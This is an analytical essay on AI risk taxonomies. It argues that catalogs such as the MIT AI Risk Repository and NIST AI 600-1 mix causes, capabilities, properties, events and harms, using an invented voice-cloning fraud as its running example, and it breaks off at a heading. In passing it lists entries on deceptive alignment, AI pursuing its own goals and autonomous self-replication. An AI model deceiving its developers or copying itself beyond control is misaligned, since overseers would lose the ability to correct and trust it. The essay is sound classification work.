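# Mixing capabilities, hazards, harms and causes as units in AI risk taxonomies

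## What an entry in an AI risk catalog can name

An AI risk catalog is a published list of AI risks that many organizations can share. Standards bodies, governments, universities and companies have produced them, and one of the largest, the MIT AI Risk Repository, collects entries from dozens of others. To find out what could go wrong with a system, a company can check whether each entry in a catalog applies. A catalog that groups its entries into classes, with headings and subheadings, is also a taxonomy.

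Most entries are a word or two with a short description. Typical entries include autonomous replication, fraud, misuse and opacity. All four are nouns for something unwelcome, but they name different kinds of things. Autonomous replication is a capability, meaning that the system can copy itself to other computers and keep running there without human help. Fraud is a harm that people suffer, while misuse is a cause of harm. Opacity is a property of the system, meaning that nobody, including its developers, can tell why it produces its outputs.

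An entry's unit is the kind of thing it names. Five units are enough to describe the entries: cause, capability, property, event and harm. A list is mixed if entries at the same level have different units.

### A fraud with a cloned voice

This invented case contains all five. A man in debt decides to get money by deceit. He finds a recording of a student online and uploads it to a commercial voice-cloning service, which can produce any sentence in the student's voice. The output carries no mark to show a listener or a phone company that a machine made it. On 3 March the man rings the student's grandmother and plays her a plea for bail money in her grandson's voice. She transfers €9,000 and never gets it back.

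The man's decision is the cause, which starts the chain toward harm. The service's power to imitate a voice is a capability, something an AI system can do whether or not it ever does it. The missing mark is a property, a lasting feature of a system other than a capability. Tendencies, such as a tendency to deceive, are also properties, and researchers often call them propensities. The phone call is an event, because it happens at a time and may lead to harm. The grandmother's loss is the harm, which in general means damage to people, property, institutions or the environment. The chain is the full series of steps, in order. A source is anything earlier in the chain that contributes to the harm, so the man's decision, the imitation and the missing mark are all sources.

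It is easy to confuse the cause with the capability in this case. The voice-cloning service made the man's deceit cheap and convincing, but it did not cause the call. He could have hired a mimic instead, and other customers use the same capability to record audiobooks.

Where the chain starts and ends depends partly on who is tracing it. Someone who wants to regulate voice cloning might start earlier, with the developer's decision not to check whether customers have a right to the voices they upload, and call that decision the cause. Someone who studies poverty in old age might extend the chain past the transfer, to the rent that the grandmother can no longer pay.

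### How the standards define the terms

Risk managers and safety engineers named the parts of such chains before anyone compiled lists of AI risks, but they did so in two traditions that never quite merged. *Risk management* (2018), known as ISO 31000, from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), is the standard text of the general tradition and covers any type of risk an organization may face. The safety tradition has *Safety aspects* (2014), known as Guide 51, which ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) wrote for committees that draft safety standards. The terms in the two texts correspond roughly as follows.

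| Part of the chain | ISO 31000 | ISO/IEC Guide 51 | The cloned-voice fraud |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beginning | Risk source: an element that, alone or in combination, can give rise to risk | Hazard: a potential source of harm | The cloning service and what it can do |
| Middle | Event: an occurrence, or a change of a particular set of circumstances | Hazardous event: an event that can cause harm | The call on 3 March |
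| End | Consequence: the outcome of an event, affecting objectives | Harm: injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment | The lost €9,000 |
| Whole | Risk: the effect of uncertainty on objectives | Risk: the probability of harm combined with its severity | How often such calls succeed, and what they cost |

The list of terms in ISO 31000 includes neither hazard nor harm. In that standard, consequences and risks can be good or bad. A later ISO vocabulary, whose final draft is ISO's *Risk management* (2021), defines hazard as "source of potential harm", with a note that a hazard can be a risk source.

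The EU AI Act follows the safety tradition. The European Commission's *Article 3* defines risk as the combination of the probability that harm occurs and the severity of that harm, which is almost word for word the definition in ISO/IEC Guide 51.

The difference matters for whose loss counts. *Developing a taxonomy of AI risks for organisations*, Leone de Castris's post for the Alan Turing Institute, separates an "organisational" approach, which looks at effects on the objectives of the organization managing the risk, from a "product safety" approach, which looks at harm to individuals and society. For the company behind the cloning service, the organizational risk in the fraud is a lawsuit, bad press or a drop in sales, and the grandmother's €9,000 loss counts only if the company has made the safety of strangers one of its objectives. Under the AI Act, her loss is the starting point. Europe's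 draft standard on AI risk management, meant to help companies comply with the Act, is not for managing risks that organizations face, according to iTeh Standards' *AI Risk Management*, a sales page for the draft.

In the safety tradition, a risk is also a magnitude, with a probability and a severity. By that standard, hardly any catalog entry is a risk. "Opacity", for example, has no probability or severity until somebody describes a particular system in a particular setting. Even official glossaries are inconsistent about this. The lexicon of OPSS, the UK government's product safety office, defines risk as a function of the level of a hazard and the likelihood that it will cause harm, then a few lines later as "an event that can have negative impact".

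In *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, written for the security firm Trail of Bits and reissued as a preprint in June 2026, Khlaaf (2023) observes that AI researchers often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can result in a system producing harm, and a risk as an assessment of how likely the hazard is to become reality and how severe that would be. In Khlaaf's example, the hazard is that a language model's completions encode bias that harms or favors some groups of people. The risk is a pair of ratings for that hazard. Severity is "critical", because incitement, radicalization or discrimination could lead to physical or mental injuries to several people, and likelihood is "occasional", between one in a thousand and one in ten. The example separates hazard from risk less cleanly than the definitions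 do, because the hazard as worded already includes harm to groups, and harm is counted again under severity. Still, the example shows that a bare catalog entry lacks ratings of severity and likelihood.

### Three places for the word "hazard"

The OECD, an intergovernmental policy organization, uses "hazard" for a different part of the chain. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI hazard as "an event, circumstance or series of events" in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system could plausibly lead to an AI incident. It defines an AI incident in the same way, except that harm does occur. Both definitions cover the same harms: injury to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect fundamental, labor and intellectual property rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment.

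If the grandmother sees through the trick and hangs up, the call is a near miss, which the OECD's clarifications explicitly count as an AI hazard. If she pays, the call is part of an AI incident. Under ISO/IEC Guide 51, the call is a hazardous event in both cases, and the hazard is the cloning service, which exists before and after the call. If two companies used these different definitions, a regulator who asked for their hazards could receive a list of systems from one and a log of failed scams from the other.

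The OECD definition can still be read to include the cloning service. "Circumstance" can cover a standing state of affairs, and another of Perset and Aranda's clarifications counts elements of a system's design, training and operating context as hazards. But the OECD's shorter statements leave out that clarification. *Name it to tame it*, the post that presented the definitions to a wider public, defines an AI hazard as an event in which the development or use of an AI system is potentially harmful. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) repeats the 2024 definition without the clarification. The OECD probably prefers events because of how it uses the term "hazard". Its AI Incidents Monitor finds incidents and hazards in news reports, and journalists write far more about what happened than about what a system could do.

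Leone de Castris uses "hazard" in yet another way. A table in the post pairs "AI risk sources" with "AI hazards". The sources include misuse, a system's capabilities and lack of transparency. The hazards include damage to property and damage to health and safety, which Guide 51 defines as harm. So "hazard" comes at the beginning of the chain for the safety engineers, mostly in the middle for the OECD, and partly at the end in this table.

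### Why "hazard" names a role

Anything that could cause harm can be called a hazard, whether it is a capability, a property or a situation. The word describes a role rather than a kind of thing, just as "tenant" means that a person rents a flat and implies nothing else about them.

Older safety practice also mixes these units under the word "hazard". ISO 14971, the risk management standard for medical devices, gives examples of hazards that range from chemical materials and electrical energy to incorrect information in manuals or on displays. The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, says the information example often confuses people because wrong information cannot hurt anyone directly and only contributes to a chain that ends in a hazard. It adds that many companies have adopted narrower definitions for that reason. IEC (2013), a vocabulary of electrical terms, notes that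 English speakers may qualify "hazard" by its origin, as in "toxic hazard", or by the expected harm, as in "drowning hazard". In French, *risque* can mean both the hazard and the risk.

The same point helps with a puzzle about safety cases. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) compare the safety cases that AI researchers have begun to write with those of safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They treat it as well established that goal misspecification is a hazard. Goal misspecification means that the goal a developer gives a system differs from the goal the developer had in mind. They then ask whether it becomes a hazardous event only once it causes billions of dollars of damage, a threshold they find in earlier work on AI safety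 cases, or once somebody could reasonably foresee a certain number of deaths. They also ask whether it is a hazard only in a superintelligent system that schemes against its makers, and who decides.

Feakins and colleagues take their definitions from Guide 51, under which any potential source of harm is a hazard, however small the harm. The size of the harm is its severity, which is one of the two components of risk. A misspecified goal in a film recommender and one in the software of a power station are therefore both hazards if each could hurt somebody, but their risks differ. The threshold of billions of dollars only determines which hazards a safety case has to address.

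Whether a flaw can hurt anyone depends on what the system controls and who relies on it. Reasonable people will draw that line differently, so it is fair to ask who decides. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) treats the capabilities of models as hazards and concedes that telling hazards from other risk sources is somewhat subjective. A heading such as "AI hazards" therefore puts almost no limit on what kinds of things can be listed under it.

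### Four questions for sorting an entry

Sorting by unit needs questions about the entry itself. Four of them do most of the work:

1. Could it be true while nothing has happened? If so, the entry names a capability or a property.
2. Does it have a date? Then it names an event.
3. Can a reader tell from it who is worse off? Then it names a harm.
4. Can a reader tell from it what set the chain going? Then it names a cause.

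Grammar usually distinguishes capabilities from properties, a distinction Question 1 does not make. A capability completes the sentence "the system can...", and a property completes "the system is..." or "the system tends to...".

Opacity is easy to classify as a property of a system. A system can be opaque for years without incident, opacity doesn't happen on a particular date, and the term doesn't imply a victim or a culprit.

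In an AI risk catalog, "autonomous replication" normally refers to a system's ability to copy itself, so the entry names a capability. In an incident report, the same phrase would refer to an event, such as a system copying itself in a data center on a particular night.

For fraud, the answer to question 1 is no, and the answer to the other three is yes, at least in part, since every fraud has a date, a victim and a deceiver. Catalogs include fraud because of the victim's loss. Without the loss, there is only an attempted fraud, which is a near miss. It therefore makes most sense to count fraud as a harm whose name also refers to an event. It is debatable whether lost money is "damage to property" in the sense of ISO/IEC Guide 51, but Perset and Aranda settle the question for the OECD's definitions by placing financial harm under harm to property.

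Misuse answers question 4, but the word can refer to different causes. In the International AI Safety Report 2026, as ASIS International summarizes it, misuse risks arise when someone intentionally uses an AI system to cause harm or for criminal purposes. The man with the cloned voice fits that definition. In Guide 51, "reasonably foreseeable misuse" is use that the supplier did not intend but that follows from readily predictable human behavior, and the guide lists children and elderly people among the users to consider. A child who takes medical advice from a chatbot built for games misuses it in this sense, without any bad intent. The OECD's notion of use includes both intentional and unintentional misuse. Two catalogs that list "misuse" may therefore use the same unit, a cause, but cover different behavior.

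Goal misspecification is harder to place. The system has the wrong goal from the end of its training, before it has done anything, so question 1 points to a property. A developer's mistake put the goal there, so question 4 points to a cause. The term alone doesn't settle which is meant, but a full sentence does. "The developer specified the wrong goal" is a cause, "the system pursues a goal that nobody wanted" is a property, and a catalog that needs both should have two entries. Any entry that gets more than one yes can be handled in much the same way.

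Asking these questions also exposes errors in careful work. Feakins and colleagues build their example safety case around two "hazardous events", CBRN capabilities (the ability to help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons) and deceptive alignment (in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals). Neither happens at a particular time. Under the definition of a hazardous event that the paper quotes, the capability and the deceptive tendency would be hazards, and the event would be something that such a system does, or that somebody does with its help.

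### Threat models and catalogs

The same paper likens a hazardous event to what AI safety researchers call a threat model, though a threat model usually covers more of the chain than one event. It describes who or what could cause harm with an AI system, by which steps, and with what result. For the cloning service, a threat model might describe a person with no technical skill who uploads a short public recording, generates an urgent request for money, phones an older relative of the speaker, and takes the money before the family can check the story. The developer can then look for the step that is easiest to block, perhaps by requiring proof of consent before anyone uploads a voice. According to the IISD, a policy institute, the International AI Safety Report 2026 recommends threat modeling for identifying vulnerabilities.

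The term "threat modeling" comes from cybersecurity, and people in neighboring fields object to its broader use. Khlaaf argues that threat modeling is meant to protect a system from its surroundings, while safety work is meant to protect the surroundings from the system, so threat modeling is poorly suited to the harms that AI models cause. Chin prefers "risk modeling" because "threat" implies an attacker and some AI risks have none. The broader sense of the term replaces the attacker with "who or what", so it covers accidents as well as crimes.

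A catalog has a more modest job than a threat model. Leone de Castris argues that many uses of AI have a baseline of risks in common, and that a shared list helps each organization identify at least some of those that apply to it. Perset and Aranda add that countries need common terms to learn from each other's failures and avoid repeating them. Khlaaf criticizes lists that try to collect every hazard and harm of machine learning because they do not show how the harms would arise in a specific system, how probable they are, or how anyone could find them. That is true of most catalogs, but only a threat model can provide those details, because a list for everyone has to leave out the particulars of any one system.

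An organization that uses the catalog has to fill in what each entry leaves out, and the amount of work depends on what kind of thing the entry names. "Fraud" implies a victim, so the organization has to work backward to the culprit and the capability involved. "Autonomous replication" names a capability, so the organization has to work out who could be harmed. "Opacity" names a feature of the system, so the organization has to work out how that feature could lead to harm and who would be harmed.

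## How the main shared catalogs mix the units

The MIT AI Risk Repository is the best catalog to start with because its builders compiled it from other catalogs and kept close to the original wording. *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri et al., 2024) introduced it as a database of 777 risks from 43 documents. The version published in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026 has 1,725 risks from 74 documents.

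### How the MIT team collected the risks

In April 2024 the team searched Scopus, a database of academic literature, and seven preprint servers for work on artificial intelligence that mentioned a framework, taxonomy or review together with "risk", "harm" or "hazard". The search therefore treated a list of hazards and a list of harms alike.

The searches and tips from experts produced 17,288 articles. The team screened 7,945 of them, read 91 in full and kept 43. Later recommendations have added another 31 documents. Among other exclusions, the team left out documents that discussed the impacts of AI without naming specific risks, and documents that discussed sources of risk only in the abstract. Both rules make sense for a collection of risks, but they probably removed some of the texts most likely to cover only causes or only harms.

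The team copied the risks from each document as nearly verbatim as they could, with page numbers. They coded each risk as its author had presented it and tried not to guess what the author might have meant. Only three of the first 43 documents defined "risk", and their definitions differed: the impact of uncertainty on objectives, the consequence of an event combined with its likelihood, and the product of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. One entry in the database, "Resilience against adversarial attacks and distribution shift", describes a property that a developer would want rather than a risk.

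### Two classifications that would not merge

The team organized the entries using best-fit framework synthesis, which starts from an existing classification. Coders try the classification on a sample of entries, change it wherever entries don't fit, and repeat until no more changes are needed.

Slattery and colleagues had hoped for a single classification, but they report in the 2024 version that the documents contained two types that they could not combine. One sorted the causes of risk, with categories such as "Diffusion of responsibility" and "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". The other sorted hazards and harms, with categories such as "Misuse" and "Noisy Training Data". Entries from one type had no natural place in the other, so the team built two classifications and applied both to the same entries.

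For causes, the MIT coders started from Yampolskiy's *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous Artificial Intelligence* (2016). Yampolskiy distinguishes eight pathways by when an AI system becomes dangerous (before or after deployment) and how (on purpose, by mistake, through its environment, or independently). The coders found "cause" too broad to code with, since a risk's intent and timing also seemed to belong to its cause, so they replaced it with "actor". They changed "actor" to "entity" after a reviewer objected that people use guns to kill people but guns are not actors. The finished Causal Taxonomy records whether a human or an AI system causes the risk, whether the outcome is intended, and whether the risk arises before or after deployment, with an "other" option for each.

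The repository's classification of hazards and harms started from *Taxonomy of Risks posed by Language Models* (Weidinger, Uesato and colleagues, 2022). The resulting Domain Taxonomy has seven domains and, since the latest revision, 24 subdomains. It is the part of the repository that people are most likely to use as a list of AI risks.

The split removed only some causes from the Domain Taxonomy, because the team distinguished the two types of taxonomy mainly by generality. They called the Domain Taxonomy "mid-level" and the other "high-level". Misuse and noisy training data come early in the causal chain, but they are quite specific, so the team put them in the Domain Taxonomy.

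The team also describes the Domain Taxonomy in more than one way. In the journal version, *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026), the summary says that the taxonomy classifies risks "by their effects", while the body refers to "types of hazards and harms" and a figure caption to "type of harm".

### The 24 subdomains by unit

The table below sorts the subdomains by applying the four questions from the previous section to their titles. The last column gives an alternative where the title joins two units, the article's short description opens with a different unit, or no unit fits well. The sorting takes judgment, and Slattery and colleagues have not yet tested whether outsiders would even agree on which subdomain a risk belongs to.

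| Subdomain | Unit | Could also be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1.1 Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | Harm | |
| 1.2 Exposure to toxic content | Event | |
| 1.3 Unequal performance across groups | Property | |
| 2.1 Compromise of privacy | Harm | Event (a leak) |
| 2.2 Security vulnerabilities and attacks | Property | Event (an attack) |
| 3.1 False or misleading information | Event | |
| 3.2 Pollution of the information ecosystem, loss of consensus reality | Harm | Event |
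| 4.1 Disinformation, surveillance and influence at scale | Event | Cause |
| 4.2 Cyberattacks, weapon development or use, mass harm | Event | Harm or cause |
| 4.3 Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation | Harm | Event or cause |
| 5.1 Overreliance and unsafe use | Cause | |
| 5.2 Loss of human agency and autonomy | Harm | Cause (delegating decisions) |
| 6.1 Power centralization, unfair distribution of benefits | Harm | |
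| 6.2 Increased inequality, decline in employment quality | Harm | |
| 6.3 Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort | Harm | Capability |
| 6.4 Competitive dynamics | Cause | |
| 6.5 Governance failure | Cause | None (a missing safeguard) |
| 6.6 Environmental harm | Harm | |
| 7.1 AI pursuing its own goals in conflict with human goals | Property | Event |
| 7.2 AI possessing dangerous capabilities | Capability | |
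| 7.3 Lack of capability or robustness | Property | |
| 7.4 Lack of transparency or interpretability | Property | |
| 7.5 AI welfare and rights | None (a topic) | Harm (to AI systems) |
| 7.6 Multi-agent risks | Event | Property |

Half of the 24 subdomains are doubtful. The table below gives the counts, and its last column adds up the shares of the repository's risks that the MIT coders placed in each group of subdomains. These figures are approximate because of rounding.

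| Unit | Subdomains | Clear cases among them | Share of all risks |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Harm | 9 | 4 | 34% |
| Event | 5 | 2 | 25% |
| Property | 5 | 3 | 26% |
| Cause | 3 | 2 | 9% |
| Capability | 1 | 1 | 5% |
| None | 1 | 0 | under 1% |

The twelve clear cases alone include all five units, so the taxonomy mixes units however the doubtful cases are classified. Depending on that classification, between four and eleven cases name harms, and even eleven is fewer than half of the total.

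The word "effects" can fairly include events, since each event is an effect of whatever came before it. On that reading, fourteen subdomains name effects, but nine still name sources and AI welfare names a topic. Lack of transparency is not an effect of using AI in any ordinary sense. Slattery and colleagues describe competitive dynamics as a race between developers that increases the risk that they release unsafe systems, which makes the race a cause.

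The seven domain headings also mix units, with harms in one, malicious actors in another and software weaknesses in a third. Domain 6 is called "Socioeconomic & environmental harms", but it includes competitive dynamics and governance failure. Domain 4, "Malicious actors & misuse", is named after a cause, and its three subdomains are mostly named after what those actors do.

### Where the mixture came from

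Some of the mixing was already in the taxonomy used as the starting point. Weidinger and colleagues identify twenty-one risks of language models in six areas: discrimination, hate speech and exclusion; information hazards; misinformation harms; malicious uses; human-computer interaction harms; and environmental and socioeconomic harms. The headings include a hazard, several harms and a kind of use. The entries are mixed too. "Undermining creative economies" is a harm, while "Assisting code generation for cyber security threats" is something a model can do. DeepMind, where the lead author worked, announced an earlier version of the taxonomy as a classification of "risks and failure modes", and a failure mode is a way for a system to go wrong, whether or not anyone is harmed.

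Still, most of the six areas lean toward harm, and the MIT team had to add to them. In a first sample of 100 risks, the ones that most often didn't fit concerned the safety and failures of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition or weak governance. The team added a seventh domain and several subdomains for these risks, and added AI welfare after coding another 100. One coder then coded the remaining 577.

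Seven of the nine subdomains that name sources were added in this way. The other two, unequal performance and overreliance, have counterparts in Weidinger and colleagues' list. The method explains this fairly well, since best-fit synthesis adds categories for risks that do not fit the existing ones and has no rule against a new category whose unit differs from its neighbors'. The coders recorded each risk as its paper presented it, so when a paper listed opacity as a risk, they needed a category for it.

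The team did divide one category by unit. An early version of 7.1, on AI systems with goals of their own, included both misaligned behavior and the capabilities such a system might use, such as persuading people or obtaining weapons. The team noticed the difference and moved the capabilities to a new subdomain, 7.2. They could have checked the other categories in the same way, but each further division would have made the taxonomy longer, and much of its appeal is that it is short.

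### The twelve risks of NIST AI 600-1

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its Generative AI Profile, usually called NIST AI 600-1, in 2024. It lists twelve risks that generative AI creates or makes worse, each with a name and a short definition. Four of the names (data privacy, information integrity, information security and intellectual property) are no use for sorting because they refer to things worth protecting. Two others, "human-AI configuration" and "value chain and component integration", describe an arrangement. The table sorts these six risks by their definitions.

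| Risk in NIST AI 600-1 | Unit | Could also be |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CBRN information or capabilities | Capability | |
| Confabulation (confident false statements) | Event | Property |
| Dangerous, violent or hateful content | Event | Capability |
| Data privacy | Harm | Event |
| Environmental impacts | Harm | |
| Harmful bias or homogenization | Property | Harm |
| Human-AI configuration | Cause | None (a situation) |
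| Information integrity | Capability | Harm |
| Information security | Capability | Property |
| Intellectual property | Capability | Harm |
| Obscene, degrading or abusive content | Event | Capability |
| Value chain and component integration | Property | Cause |

The twelve entries consist of four capabilities, three events, two harms, two properties and one cause. Only the CBRN entry and environmental impacts clearly fit one type, so the exact counts are less reliable than those for MIT.

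Six of NIST's definitions of generative AI risks begin with something the technology makes easier, such as access to weapons knowledge, the production of abusive images or the unauthorized copying of protected work. In each, NIST describes a change in what people can do and mentions the resulting damage afterward, if at all. This is sensible for a policy on generative AI, since abusive images existed before the technology and the policy is about the difference it makes. But the same list includes environmental impacts, whose definition begins with the damage.

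### Four other catalogs

IBM's AI Risk Atlas divides risks by where they arise in the life of a system. It has groups for training data, user input, output and non-technical risks, and IBM has since added risks of AI agents. This lets engineers go straight to the part of the system they work on, but a group based on location can contain any unit. The output group contains hallucination, which is an event, and unexplainable output, which is a property. The non-technical group contains the impact on jobs, which is a harm, and the lack of system transparency, which is a property.

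AIR 2024, by Zeng, Klyman and colleagues, draws its categories from government policies in the European Union, the United States and China and from AI companies' policies. It has 314 specific categories in four tiers. The top tier consists of system and operational risks, content safety risks, societal risks, and legal and rights-related risks. Company policies mostly list what customers may not do, so a large part of the catalog consists of forbidden uses and content. These categories are narrower than MIT's subdomains and much easier to test, since a tester can ask a model for malware and check the response. The catalog also includes categories of another kind, such as the security of the system itself.

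China's AI Safety Governance Framework, published in 2024 by the national cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, separates the inherent risks of the technology, which lie in models, data and systems, from the risks of applying it, which range from crime to the manipulation of opinion. A 2025 revision added a third group for the knock-on effects of applications on society, such as those on employment. Of the catalogs here, this one comes closest to following the chain from source to harm, but its inherent risks include both poor explainability, which is a property, and data leaks, which are events and may well be harms.

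The International AI Safety Report 2026, which an international group of experts wrote for governments, sorts risks into three groups: malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Malicious use is a cause, a malfunction is an event, and "systemic" describes how widely damage spreads. The topics within the groups are mixed in the same way. Cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons appear under malicious use, loss of control under malfunctions, and effects on the labor market under systemic risks. The report covers what AI systems can do in a separate chapter before it turns to risks, so it does not list dangerous capabilities as a risk of their own, whereas MIT does in 7.2.

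### Critics of the mixture

The most direct criticism of MIT's taxonomy is in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues, 2024), a catalog the AI Standards Lab compiled for people who write safety standards. Gipiškis and colleagues observe that MIT's two classifications do not cleanly separate cause from effect, because some categories in the Domain Taxonomy, such as the seventh domain on system safety, failures and limitations, can also count as causal factors. They propose separate lists of harms and sources instead.

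Slattery and colleagues' own cross-tabulation of the two classifications supports this point. In each of the three subdomains under "Malicious actors & misuse" (domain 4), between 68% and 77% of the risks are caused intentionally by humans. In the subdomain on inequality and employment, no combination of entity and intent exceeds 25%. A strong link between domain and cause proves little by itself, since some harms have one typical cause. But domain 4 is about malicious actors by definition, so anyone who knows that a risk belongs there already knows most of its causal code.

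Gipiškis and colleagues also compare their "risk sources" to what MIT calls "risks". They define risk sources as upstream of harms, so they take MIT's entries to be mainly sources, whereas according to the summary in *Patterns* the entries are classified by effects. Their own catalog also mixes units, since it collects risk sources but has a long section headed "Impacts of AI". They explain, however, that they chose the headings to help readers search and did not intend them as a taxonomy.

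Pownall and Kanayama (2025), in *Risks vs. Harms*, argue more broadly that industry and academia regularly confuse risks with harms, and that this can lead to misguided laws and to companies neglecting damage that is already happening. Pownall founded AIAAIC, a public record of AI incidents, and Kanayama is a privacy lawyer who contributes to it. They cite a Microsoft taxonomy that counts "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm, although a missing fail-safe hurts nobody until something else goes wrong. They also cite Critch and Russell's 2023 paper on societal-scale risks, which lists security breaches as a type of harm alongside lost money and damaged reputations, although a breach may not hurt anyone. Pownall and Kanayama have a stake in the matter, since they report that the International AI Safety Report of 2025 described an AIAAIC taxonomy of harms as a taxonomy of hazards.

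The examples all concern units, but Pownall and Kanayama distinguish risks from harms by time. They define risks as negative impacts that will occur and harms as damage or loss that has already occurred. ISO 31000 instead defines risk in terms of uncertainty, and Guide 51 in terms of probability and severity. Neither definition requires that a risk come true.

In the cloned-voice fraud, Pownall and Kanayama's definition makes the grandmother's lost €9,000 a risk on 2 March and a harm on 4 March, though the unit is the same on both days. The missing mark on the recording is never a risk or a harm, so the definition has no place for the entries that cause the mixing. A catalog could follow the definition exactly, with one column for the future and one for the past, and still mix fail-safes with financial losses in the first column.

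They also suggest that companies may prefer to talk about risk because it turns attention away from damage that has already happened. This is plausible, but they give no example of a company choosing the word for that reason. For the MIT taxonomy at least, the record of how the coders worked gives a more ordinary explanation.

### The case for a mixed list

A mixed list may work well for some purposes. Despite their criticism, Gipiškis and colleagues give the best argument for it. They say that the hard part of identifying risks is to overlook nothing, and that engineers who work at the edge of a technology should use several tools, such as hiring experienced specialists and using a checklist. A checklist works by reminding people of risks, so it hardly matters whether "opacity" and "fraud" are the same kind of thing, as long as neither is missing. Gipiškis and colleagues conclude that a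 list's completeness matters more than its organization, and that there is no obvious best way to organize one. Slattery and colleagues likewise recommend the 24 subdomains as a checklist for design reviews.

A second advantage of a mixed list is that it keeps the terms people already use. Lawmakers, journalists and engineers talk about opacity, misuse and job losses together, and a catalog that uses their terms is easier to search. Readers can also check the original wording, because the MIT team recorded quotations and page numbers. If the coders had translated every entry into a harm, they would have had to invent victims where the sources named none.

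Some concerns also involve harms that nobody can yet specify. For example, there is no settled answer about who would be worse off, and how, if an AI system could copy itself to other computers. Anyone listing only harms would have to choose one of the imagined scenarios or leave the capability out. The history of the MIT taxonomy supports this argument. Its coders began with a scheme that leaned toward harms, and the risks they most often failed to place concerned the safety and failures of the AI systems themselves.

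Harms that people can name in advance do not need this help. Ten of the twenty risks that Slattery and colleagues reproduce from Weidinger and colleagues' list, including help with fraud, were "anticipated" in 2022, and Weidinger and colleagues could describe the victims well enough. So this argument applies mainly to capabilities, a few properties such as a tendency to deceive, and AI welfare. It supports including sources somewhere in a catalog, but it doesn't address whether they should be in the same column as harms.

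The defense holds for a team that wants a reminder of what could go wrong, provided that somebody then works out the rest of the chain for each entry that applies. It also holds for newcomers who want an overview of the field and for researchers looking for earlier work on a topic.

The shared catalogs are not suited to assessing a particular system. *Assessing Language Model Deployment with Risk Cards* (2023) calls taxonomies of harm "invaluable for mapping the harm landscape" but too broad for assessing individual risks. False information, for example, may be a high risk when someone asks a model about politics and a low one when someone asks it for a story. A list with only one unit would have this problem too, but a mixed list adds another. An assessor can rate the severity of a loss of privacy directly, but has to decide what competitive dynamics would lead to before rating their severity.

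Slattery and colleagues also suggest that an organization can demonstrate due diligence by documenting how it addresses each relevant subdomain. Mixing units makes this difficult, because "address" means something different for each unit. The voice-cloning company could address fraud by compensating victims, and lack of transparency by marking its recordings. It could do very little about governance failure, except perhaps raise the issue with its government.

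## Double counting, false gaps and disputed classification

A company using a mixed list usually starts with scenarios, which are short accounts of how something could go wrong, and looks for the entry where each one belongs. Many scenarios fit several entries, because each entry names one link in a causal chain, such as a capability or a harm, while a scenario covers the whole chain. The number of matches depends on how many of those links the compilers happened to list.

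### One fraud in three rows

Suppose a manufacturer keeps a register of AI risks with rows for misuse (a cause), voice cloning (a capability) and fraud (a harm). Its security team has recorded one scenario, in which a criminal clones the finance director's voice, phones the treasury department and gets $50 million transferred abroad. The team puts the chance at 2% a year, so the expected loss is 0.02 × $50 million, or $1 million a year.

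Three colleagues then fill in one row each. The one responsible for misuse thinks of the phone call and enters $1 million, and the other two do the same. Each entry is correct by itself, but the column adds up to $3 million. If a supplier now offers a call-back system that would stop this fraud completely for $2 million a year, buying it would appear to save the company $1 million a year but would actually lose it $1 million a year.

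Chances go wrong in the same way. For any three events A, B and C,

P(A or B or C) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

The two sides are equal only if there is no chance that two of the events happen together. The left side is also at least as large as the largest of the three chances. Three rows at 2% each could therefore have a combined chance anywhere between 2% and 6%, and narrowing that range requires looking at the scenarios behind the rows. Here the combined chance is 2%, because all three rows describe the same phone call.

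Expected losses are easier to add than probabilities. Their sum is exact even when the events are linked, as long as each dollar of loss is counted in only one row.

Dividing the total by three would not correct the register, because rows rarely overlap completely. Suppose the fraud row also includes invoices forged with a chatbot, with an expected loss of $500,000, and the misuse row includes the call, the invoices and a further $250,000 for malware. The rows now add up to $4.25 million, with $1.75 million for misuse, $1 million for voice cloning and $1.5 million for fraud. A third of that sum is about $1.42 million, but the true total is $1.75 million.

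Double counting also inflates some risks more than others. A misuse scenario can match separate rows for the criminal's intent, the system's capability and the victim's loss, whereas the electricity use of data centers probably matches only the row for environmental harm. A ranking based on these totals favors the risks whose causal chains the catalog describes in the most detail. The call can also go uncounted if each colleague assumes that someone else's row includes it.

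### One label or several

Compilers can prevent double counting by allowing each item only one entry. The MIT coders did this by putting each risk in its most relevant subdomain, though Slattery and colleagues say that many risks span several domains. For example, they note that AI-generated disinformation could go under misinformation or malicious actors. Using one label per risk keeps the total correct, but each subdomain's share depends on which link in the causal chain the coder considered most relevant.

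*RiskNet* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) used software to group 264,776 news reports in several languages into 54,386 real incidents. As a compromise, it gives each incident one causal tag, which combines entity, intent and timing, but allows several domain tags. The cloned-voice fraud could be tagged both as fraud and as false information. This keeps more information about each incident, but the domain tags add up to more than the number of incidents. One table gives 18% for cyberattacks and weapons and 12% for fraud and scams without indicating whether these are shares of incidents or of tags. If they are shares of incidents, they can't be added to get the proportion that involved either category, because an incident could be counted in both.

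Grouping reports by incident can itself cause double counting. In a test on 351 known incidents, the RiskNet software produced 476 groups, so it split some incidents across two or more groups.

### False gaps

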